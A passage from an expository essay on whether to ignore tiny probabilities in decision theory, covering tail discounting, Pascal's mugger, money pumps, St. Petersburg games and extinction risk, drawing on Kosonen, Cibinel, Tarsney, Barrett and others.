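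4. Rescale what remains so that it adds up to one, and take the expected value.
5. If two options tie, compare their full expected values.

In the ticket lottery, this removes tickets 1 to 10 and the ten highest. The remaining tickets run from 11 to 9,999,990, and their average prize is $5,000,000.50, the same as for the whole lottery. Raising the top prize to a quadrillion dollars (10¹⁵) increases the full expected value to about $105 million but leaves the tail-discounted value unchanged.

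The method gives the St. Petersburg game a value of about $19.95 at Borel's human threshold, close to the 19 dollars of naive discounting. With 3 per cent removed from each end, the original and improved gambles tie at about $5.11, and the tie-break correctly favours the improved one. Describing outcomes in more detail makes no difference, because splitting an outcome into equally good parts does not change how much probability lies above or below it.

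Pruss trims the ends differently. He takes half the threshold from each side and replaces the values of the extreme outcomes with the value at the cut, instead of removing those outcomes. The five highest tickets then count as if they paid 9,999,995 dollars, and the five lowest as if they paid 6. The average is again unchanged. But Pruss includes no tie-break, so under his rule the 10-dollar gift with the free ticket is still worth the same as the gift alone.

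Tail discounting, with its tie-break, avoids the failures above, but a person who uses it can still risk a huge loss for a tiny gain. In another of Kosonen's examples, with a threshold of 1 per cent, one gamble offers a 98 per cent chance of a dollar and otherwise nothing. Another offers a 99 per cent chance of a dollar and a 1 per cent chance of losing a million. Tail discounting removes the loss, so it values the dangerous gamble at a full dollar and the harmless one at about 99 cents. The ranking would be the same if the loss were a billion.

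The same person would refuse an even chance of winning a dollar or losing a million. The dangerous gamble gives her that bet with probability 2 per cent and a dollar otherwise, while the harmless gamble replaces the bet with nothing. She prefers nothing to the bet when choosing between them directly, but prefers the bet when she has only a 2 per cent chance of getting either. This reversal violates independence, a standard axiom of expected utility, and exposes her to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves her worse off for certain.

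### Cibinel's dilemma

Each repair so far has brought a new fault, and Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that no procedure will work. A discounter needs some way to distinguish the tickets in an ordinary lottery, which she should count, from the mugger's promise, which she wants to ignore. Cibinel claims that any procedure for this either leads to fanatical verdicts, as bad as those of expected utility theory, or produces cyclic preferences.

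An obvious reply is to let the threshold vary with the context, as Smith's principle permits. The threshold could be very low when someone is judging a lottery made up entirely of improbable prizes, and higher otherwise. Cibinel argues that this does not escape the dilemma. A variation on the ticket lottery shows the difficulty:

- The raised lottery pays the number on the ticket, except that the top ticket pays a quadrillion dollars.
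- The flat lottery pays 10 million dollars on every ticket except the top one, which also pays a quadrillion.
- The third option is 20 million dollars for certain.

The flat lottery is better than the raised one because it pays at least as much on every ticket. To compare the raised lottery with the certain 20 million, the person must lower her threshold enough to count single tickets. She then counts the top ticket too, so the raised lottery has an expected value of 105 million and she prefers it to the certain money. But the flat lottery has a highly probable outcome, so she returns to Borel's human threshold when she compares it with the certain 20 million. She then ignores the top ticket, values the flat lottery at 10 million, and takes the certain money, which makes her preferences cyclic.

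She could break the circle by keeping the low threshold for the last comparison, but she would then give up an almost certain 10 million dollars because of a one-in-ten-million chance. This is fanaticism, because someone could make the decisive probability as small as he liked by adding tickets without limit and raising the top prize to match.

Tail discounting with a fixed threshold avoids the circle, valuing these three options at about 5, 10 and 20 million dollars. But it leads to fanatical verdicts in other cases, because it ignores an outcome only if the outcome is extreme compared with everything else that might happen. Kosonen notes that this can keep the mugger's promise from being ignored. Suppose a woman gives a probability of one in a thousand to a heaven better than anything the mugger offers. At Borel's human threshold, the upper cut removes only a thousandth of her chance of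 heaven and does not reach the mugger's prize. If she thinks he will deliver 10²² dollars' worth of happiness with probability 10⁻²⁰, the offer is worth 100 dollars to her, so under tail discounting she should hand over the 10 dollars in her wallet. Her neighbour, who gives the mugger's promise the same probability but gives heaven none, should refuse.

Remote facts can have the same sort of influence. The following case is like those Beckstead and Thomas describe, but uses Borel's human threshold. Suppose there is exactly one chance in a million that ten people live in a distant galaxy that we cannot affect. A large project would create ten trillion happy people here if those ten exist, and nobody otherwise. A small project would create ten people here with probability 10⁻¹⁸, and only if the distant galaxy is empty. The upper cut removes the large project's entire chance of success. With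 the small project, the same cut removes only the one-in-a-million chance of the distant ten and leaves the extra 10⁻¹⁸, so the small project ranks higher. Suppose instead that the distant galaxy is certainly empty and that each project has the same chance of success as before. The cut then removes both projects' chances, and the tie-break favours the large project.

One remedy is to rank the *changes* an option makes to the status quo, from greatest loss to greatest gain, and cut the ends of that list. The woman who hopes for heaven can then refuse the mugger, because his prize is an enormous and very improbable gain, so it is cut. But Kosonen points out that a closely related rule must sometimes violate stochastic dominance.

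A broader result suggests that discounters cannot expect to avoid all of these problems. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that nobody can reject fanaticism in every case and also accept three principles: preferences never run in a circle, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be better or worse. According to an online *Summary* of the paper, the circle arises because a thorough anti-fanatic always prefers improving every outcome to moving a little probability to an astronomically better one. A series of such choices can leave her with a prospect she considers worse than the one she started with.

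Discounters may reply that they don't need to reject fanaticism in every case. Tail discounting stops the mugger when his prize is far better than anything else the victim has a serious chance of getting. But it is hardly eccentric to give heaven a probability above one in a million, so the exceptions also arise outside strange lotteries.

### The risk of human extinction

The choice of version affects how people should respond to improbable catastrophes. Kosonen cites an estimate of 1 in 15 billion for the chance that a large asteroid will wipe out humanity in the next hundred years. That is well below Borel's human threshold, so a naive discounter who used that threshold could ignore the risk. She could also ignore much greater dangers by splitting them into narrow enough possibilities. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or some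 other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) within a century. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 2 in 10 million per hour, also below the threshold.

Under tail discounting, whether extinction counts does not depend on its probability alone. Kosonen argues that extinction belongs somewhere in the middle of the range of possible futures. The future might be worse than extinction if human and animal suffering outweighs everything good, and it might be better if technology makes lives go well. She thinks both possibilities are too likely to ignore. If futures worse than extinction have a probability of 1 per cent, for example, the lower cut at Borel's human threshold removes one ten-thousandth of them and does not reach extinction. The asteroid therefore counts in full, however improbable it is.

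This argument depends on taking very bad futures seriously. If an optimist gave them a probability below one in a billion, the lower cut would remove them and the asteroid as well. The upper cut may also reduce the stakes by removing the most spectacular futures, such as the settlement of other planets. Kosonen replies that plenty of value would remain. If 11 billion people at a time lived for 80 years each, another 87,000 years on Earth would contain about 12 trillion lives.

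Rules that consider only the difference one person can make are less favourable to preventing extinction. Kosonen calculates that a gift of 10,000 dollars to asteroid detection lowers the probability of extinction by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is below even Borel's terrestrial threshold. A donor who used state discounting with that threshold would ignore the case in which her gift saves humanity, as would a donor who used the baseline version of tail discounting.

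In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen answers with the example of an asteroid heading for the Earth. Many defence systems could each fire at it for a small cost and with a tiny chance of stopping it, but together they would probably succeed. If every operator uses state discounting, nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits. The operators could avoid this by considering what they can achieve together. But donors who reasoned the same way would also have to count the risk of extinction, since many gifts combined can reduce it by more than the threshold.

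## Objections to any threshold, and the replies

If the asteroid operators lowered their threshold, someone could recreate the problem by dividing the defence among more of them, so that each had a chance of success below the new threshold. Objections of this kind apply to any threshold for ignoring small probabilities, however a discounter describes outcomes or excludes a gamble's most extreme ones.

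### Why this number?

Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the Marquis de Condorcet at 1 in 144,768, and Monton at about 1 in two quadrillion, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's figure. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, finds Condorcet's precision ridiculous and answers that the threshold is vague. Heaps of sand exist even though nobody can name the grain whose removal would stop one from being a heap. Similarly, some probabilities are clearly too small to matter, others are clearly large enough, and the range between them is unsettled.

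This answers the demand for an exact number. It doesn't explain why the unsettled range should lie near one in a million and not near one in a quadrillion, or why the principles of good choice should change there. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that helps donors decide where to give, illustrates the second problem with two free missile launchers. One has a one in a billion chance of stopping an asteroid, and the other has half that chance. Someone who ignores chances below one in 100 million values both at zero. She can use the full probabilities to break the tie, but then she needs to explain why the difference between two tiny chances can decide which launcher she takes, while the chance itself has no weight when she decides whether to buy one.

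Rethink Priorities bases its reply on the quality of the evidence. At a well-run casino, a gambler knows that the roulette wheel has an 18/38 chance of landing on red. At an unfamiliar one, she may think the wheel is equally likely to be fair or to always land on black. Her probability for red is then about 24 per cent, which partly reflects her ignorance about the wheel. Her probability that a mugger is honest reflects almost entirely ignorance. She has no model of the world in which one mugger in 10²⁰ pays up, and her evidence is too coarse to distinguish 10⁻¹⁵ from 10⁻²⁵. Rethink Priorities argues that she may treat such a probability as zero. The threshold lies wherever her evidence stops supporting definite probabilities, so nobody has to pick a number. The principles of choice are the same above and below the threshold, but she can no longer apply them below it.

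This reply works for the mugger's case, though it better supports the claim that we may ignore his tiny chances than the claim that we must. Someone who cannot tell 10⁻¹⁵ from 10⁻²⁵ has no better evidence for zero, and either figure would justify paying the mugger if he promised enough. The reply also does not cover cases where the chances are known. The probability that a ticket wins a fair lottery with a billion tickets is exactly 10⁻⁹, and the probability that a fair coin first lands heads on the hundredth toss is exactly 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The asteroid operators know their chances too. The philosopher Richard Chappell, whose version of the asteroid case Rethink Priorities discusses, thinks it is wrong to ignore the small chances in that case but acceptable to ignore the mugger's.

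The epistemologist Martin Smith decides which risks are de minimis (small enough to ignore) by asking what would call for an explanation. He counts an event as remote if it could happen only in abnormal circumstances. He calls this measure normic risk, and it can differ sharply from probability. A mugger producing a quadrillion happy days by magic would call for an explanation, but a particular ticket winning the lottery would not, since some ticket had to win. On his account, one may therefore ignore the mugger's promise but not the chance that the ticket wins, however many tickets there are. Smith has also argued that even 92 heads in a row from a fair coin would not be surprising, so he disagrees with Borel and would not ignore the long runs in the St. Petersburg game.

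Both accounts give a good reason to ignore the mugger, but neither supports a threshold like Borel's, because on either account a small probability is not enough by itself to justify ignoring him.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose a button pays one cent and kills the person who presses it with a probability just under one in a million. At Borel's human threshold, she ignores the risk and presses. If she sets out to press it a million times for the same reason, she stands to earn 10,000 dollars, but her chance of dying before she finishes is about 63 per cent:

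1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 0.63

Maximizing expected value avoids this problem because it counts even a small risk in every choice. Someone who values her life at more than about 10,000 dollars would refuse the first press and, for the same reason, the millionth.

In a related objection, Isaacs argued in 2016 that Nicholas Smith's principle permits arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards unless Smith gives up reasoning from dominance. Smith replied the same year. He questioned whether the principle has this consequence, a question that raises the issue of whether infinite decisions are legitimate, and argued that the consequence would not be undesirable anyway.

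The first part of that reply does not help with the button case, which involves no infinite decision. Smith can give a better answer, since he already lets the threshold vary with the decision. If the person treats the million presses as one decision, the probability of death is 63 per cent and she cannot ignore it.

The result then depends on what counts as one decision. Borel's method of counting occasions suggests dividing the tolerable risk by the number of repetitions. Someone who expects to press a button a million times should ignore only risks below 10⁻¹² per press, which keeps the total below one in a million. But she has to know the number beforehand, and it is often unclear where a series ends. A drive to the shops is part of a week's driving, a lifetime's driving and all the driving in the country. The chance of a fatal crash may be negligible over the week and close to certain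 across the country.

Judging the series can also conflict with judging the choice at hand. Once she has survived 999,999 presses, the earlier risks are over, and the next press is no more dangerous than the first. If she applies the threshold to that press alone, she presses, but to keep to a limit she set in advance, she must refuse a press whose risk her own rule treats as zero. The reply therefore works for policies such as speed limits, where someone can estimate the number of occasions and enforce a limit based on it, but it does not give an individual a general rule for single choices.

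Martin Smith's account has the opposite fault, because normic risks do not accumulate. The risk that at least one of several things will happen is only as great as the greatest of the separate risks. If each of a million machines would fail only in abnormal circumstances, one may apparently ignore the possibility that any of them will fail, even if the probability of at least one failure is 63 per cent.

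### One per cent at a time

The continuum argument considers single gambles whose probabilities fall gradually past the threshold, like the devil's offers to the dying woman. Suppose he starts with one certain year of life, and each trade multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.99. After *n* trades the probability is 0.99ⁿ, so 1,375 trades bring it just below one in a million, with a prize of 10¹³⁷⁵ years. The probability passes Borel's terrestrial threshold after 3,437 trades and his cosmic one after 11,456.

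Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of such gambles must accept one of three things:

- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however great, can make up for a slight cut in its probability.
- **Recklessness:** this is their name for fanaticism.
- **Intransitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, although A is not better than C.

If every trade is an improvement and betterness is transitive, the last gamble must be better than the sure year, however small its chance of paying off.

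A threshold view is timid, and it breaks the chain at an identifiable step. The probability is about 1.006 in a million after step 1,374 and 0.996 in a million after step 1,375. A discounter who ignores probabilities below Borel's human threshold of one in a million therefore accepts the first 1,374 trades and refuses the next, even if it would multiply the prize by a trillion.

Beckstead and Thomas make such refusals look worse by splitting a trade into smaller ones. Their method also works at the threshold. Suppose a machine has a 1.005 in a million chance of working, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. An improved machine is equally likely to work, but when it does, it saves 10,000 lives in 99 per cent of cases and 999 in the other 1 per cent. The improved machine is surely better. But a tail discounter who uses Borel's human threshold ignores the best outcomes of each gamble, up to a total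 probability of one in a million. That leaves a 0.005 in a million chance of saving 1,000 lives with the old machine and 999 with the new one, so she keeps the old one.

Barrett replies that the continuum argument relies on vagueness, much as removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, although removing them all does. He accepts that a larger prize can make up for a slightly lower probability, provided that both probabilities are large enough not to be discounted. If the boundary is vague, no single trade will seem to cross it, so each will look attractive even though the last gamble is clearly worse than the first.

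That explains well why people find every step tempting. It does less to justify a refusal, because wherever one draws a precise boundary, someone can build a pair of machines that fall on either side of it. Still, the alternatives are to accept the last gamble or give up transitivity, and anyone who finds those worse can reasonably tolerate some timidity.

Kosonen points out that a discounter will therefore pay a fixed sum to raise a probability from just below the threshold to just above it, however small the increase. The discounter at least gets a higher probability for her money, whereas in Kosonen's other money pump she gets nothing.

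### The Independence Money Pump

The money pump exploits the discounter's violation of independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third one should not reverse her preference between them. Suppose she ignores probabilities below 1 per cent and holds a free ticket that pays 1,000 dollars if a wheel stops on red, which has a probability of 1.5 per cent. A dealer tells her what he will offer.

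1. Before the spin, she may exchange her ticket for a sealed one. It also pays 1,000 dollars on red, but she pays a dollar for it, and the dealer will make her no further offers.
2. If she keeps the free ticket and the wheel stops on red, she may exchange her 1,000 dollars for a coin toss that pays 10,000 dollars on heads and nothing on tails.

She reasons backwards. If the wheel stops on red she will accept the toss, since an even chance is far above her threshold and the toss is worth 5,000 dollars to her. Keeping the free ticket therefore gives her a 0.75 per cent chance of 10,000 dollars, which she ignores. The sealed ticket gives her a 1.5 per cent chance of 1,000 dollars, which she does not ignore, so she pays the dollar for it. But she could have had the same chance for free by keeping the free ticket and refusing the toss. Someone who maximizes expected value never pays, because the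 free ticket followed by the toss is worth 75 dollars to her, and the sealed ticket is worth only 14 after the dollar she pays.

Kosonen examines several ways to avoid this problem. The discounter could be myopic and ignore her own later choices. She then keeps the free ticket, but a dealer can reverse the order of the trades. She starts with a 0.75 per cent chance of 10,000 dollars and pays a dollar to exchange it for a 1.5 per cent chance of 1,000. If the wheel stops on red, she pays again to exchange her winnings for the coin toss. She has then paid twice to return to her original gamble.

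She could instead be resolute, deciding at the start to refuse the toss and then keeping to the plan. That does her little harm here, but it leads to disaster when the stakes are losses. In Kosonen's earlier example of tail discounting, the discounter refuses an even chance of winning a dollar or losing a million when offered it directly, but prefers a 2 per cent chance of facing that bet to nothing. If she is resolute and plans to take the bet, she must go through with it if it comes up.

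A rule against paying for a plan she could get for less blocks the original swindle. But the dealer can get round the rule by making the sealed ticket very slightly less likely to pay out than the free one. The two plans then differ, so the rule no longer applies and she pays again.

No reply works against every version of the objection. A discounter may deny that a sure loss proves her preferences irrational, but the objection from Kosonen's million-dollar bet does not assume that it does. Even if she is not resolute, she would commit herself to the bet in advance if she could, which is hard to defend.

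### The fanatic's paradoxes

Fanatics face a money pump of their own. A fanatic who owns a St. Petersburg game will pay a little to exchange it for a second one, played with a separate coin, that pays a dollar more for every possible sequence of tosses. The dealer then tosses the second coin until the game ends, and the fanatic wins some finite amount. Since an unplayed St. Petersburg game is worth more to her than any finite amount, she will pay whatever the dealer asks to exchange her winnings for the first game. She then owns the game she started with and has lost both payments.

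Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness alone is enough to build such a game, without calculating expected values. The first prize is so good that an even chance of it beats some starting prize, the second is so good that a one in four chance of it beats the first, and so on. A game that offers all these prizes at those odds is better than any of its possible outcomes. They also show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any certain finite reward.

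Barrett concludes that considerations of this kind favour the discounter or favour neither side. He is right about the size of the losses, since the fanatic will hand over any sum the dealer names. But to exploit the fanatic, the dealer needs a game with infinitely many possible prizes and no upper limit, while a wheel and a coin are enough to exploit the discounter.

He has a firmer answer to the complaint that discounters let distant galaxies affect their choices. The complaint rests on separability, the principle that adding the same background to two gambles should not change their order. Fanatics cannot fully respect separability either, unless they give up stochastic dominance. Suppose one gamble pays 2 dollars if a spinner points left. If it points right, the gamble pays 4, 8, 16 dollars and so on, each prize half as likely as the one before. A second gamble swaps left and right, so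 the two have the same odds of every prize. Adding the first gamble's payout to each turns the first into an even chance of 4 dollars, a one in four chance of 8, and so on. The second becomes an even chance of 6 dollars, a one in four chance of 10, and so on, so it is now better, although the two were equally good before the addition.

Barrett acknowledges that a cap on utility can avoid the money pumps on both sides, but he thinks its implications can be worse than fanatical. Suppose you are almost certain that the world contains ten billion people, but there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that you are alone. If the value of ten billion lives is close enough to the cap, the cap makes an act that adds one person only if you are alone better than an act that adds 10⁶⁰ people only if you are not.

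### A permissive middle view

In later work, Tarsney rejects full fanaticism because of money pumps like the one with two St. Petersburg games, and full anti-fanaticism because of the circle he had already found in it. An example with a million equally likely cases illustrates the circle. Suppose someone always prefers saving one more person in every case to improving the outcome in a single case. At the start, a million people survive in each case. At each step, one more person survives in every case, but a million fewer survive in one case that has not yet had a loss. She considers each step an improvement. After a million steps, each case has gained a million people and lost a million, so she is back at the start.

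Barrett's favoured rule, which discounts improbable changes to the status quo, has the same weakness. In his example, the threshold is 5 per cent. The discounter gives up a certain million dollars for a 95 per cent chance of the million plus a sure 50 dollars, then trades that for a 90 per cent chance plus a sure 100 dollars. She ignores each loss of 5 percentage points, but the combined loss of 10 points is too large to ignore, so she pays to return to the certain million.

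Tarsney's own view is permissive. A person may maximize expected utility with a cap as high or as low as she likes, so she may act very much like a fanatic or refuse many long shots. She may also leave some preferences between safe options and long shots unsettled, as long as her plans never commit her to a stochastically dominated result. This is closer to Nicholas Smith's permission than to Monton's requirement, although the cap limits the value of outcomes, not their probabilities. Tarsney's argument depends on the premises that certain money pumps prove irrationality and that a rational person can lack a settled preference between some options.

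In practice he finds less freedom than this suggests, because we don't know how much value there is in parts of the world that our choices cannot affect, such as the lives of people and animals in the past. He puts this background uncertainty at billions of human lives or more. Suppose it spans about a billion, and compare saving one life for certain with a probability *p* of saving astronomically many. Saving one life lifts the world's total value past a given level only if the background value falls short of that level by less than one life. For a level near the middle of that range, the probability of this is roughly one in a billion. The long shot lifts the total past the same level with a probability of *p* times the probability that the background value falls short at all.

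If *p* is well above one in a billion, and extremely good and extremely bad backgrounds are not too improbable, the long shot gives the better chance of reaching any given level of total value. It is then better by stochastic dominance, whatever the person's attitude to risk. As a rule of thumb, the long shot is better when *p* exceeds the sure gain divided by the spread of the background. The argument assumes that the value of the world is the sum of the value of every life, weighted equally. Anyone who accepts this and respects stochastic dominance cannot dismiss such a long shot merely because its probability is below one in a million.

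By contrast, stochastic dominance does not require you to pay the mugger if his chance of keeping his word is 10⁻²⁰, whatever he promises. Tarsney cites an estimate that the best health charities save a life for about 3,500 dollars, so the 10 dollars in your wallet could save about 1/350 of a life. Dividing that by a billion gives roughly 3 × 10⁻¹², which is far larger than 10⁻²⁰. But the margin depends on the estimate of background uncertainty, and a spread of more than about 3 × 10¹⁷ lives would remove it.
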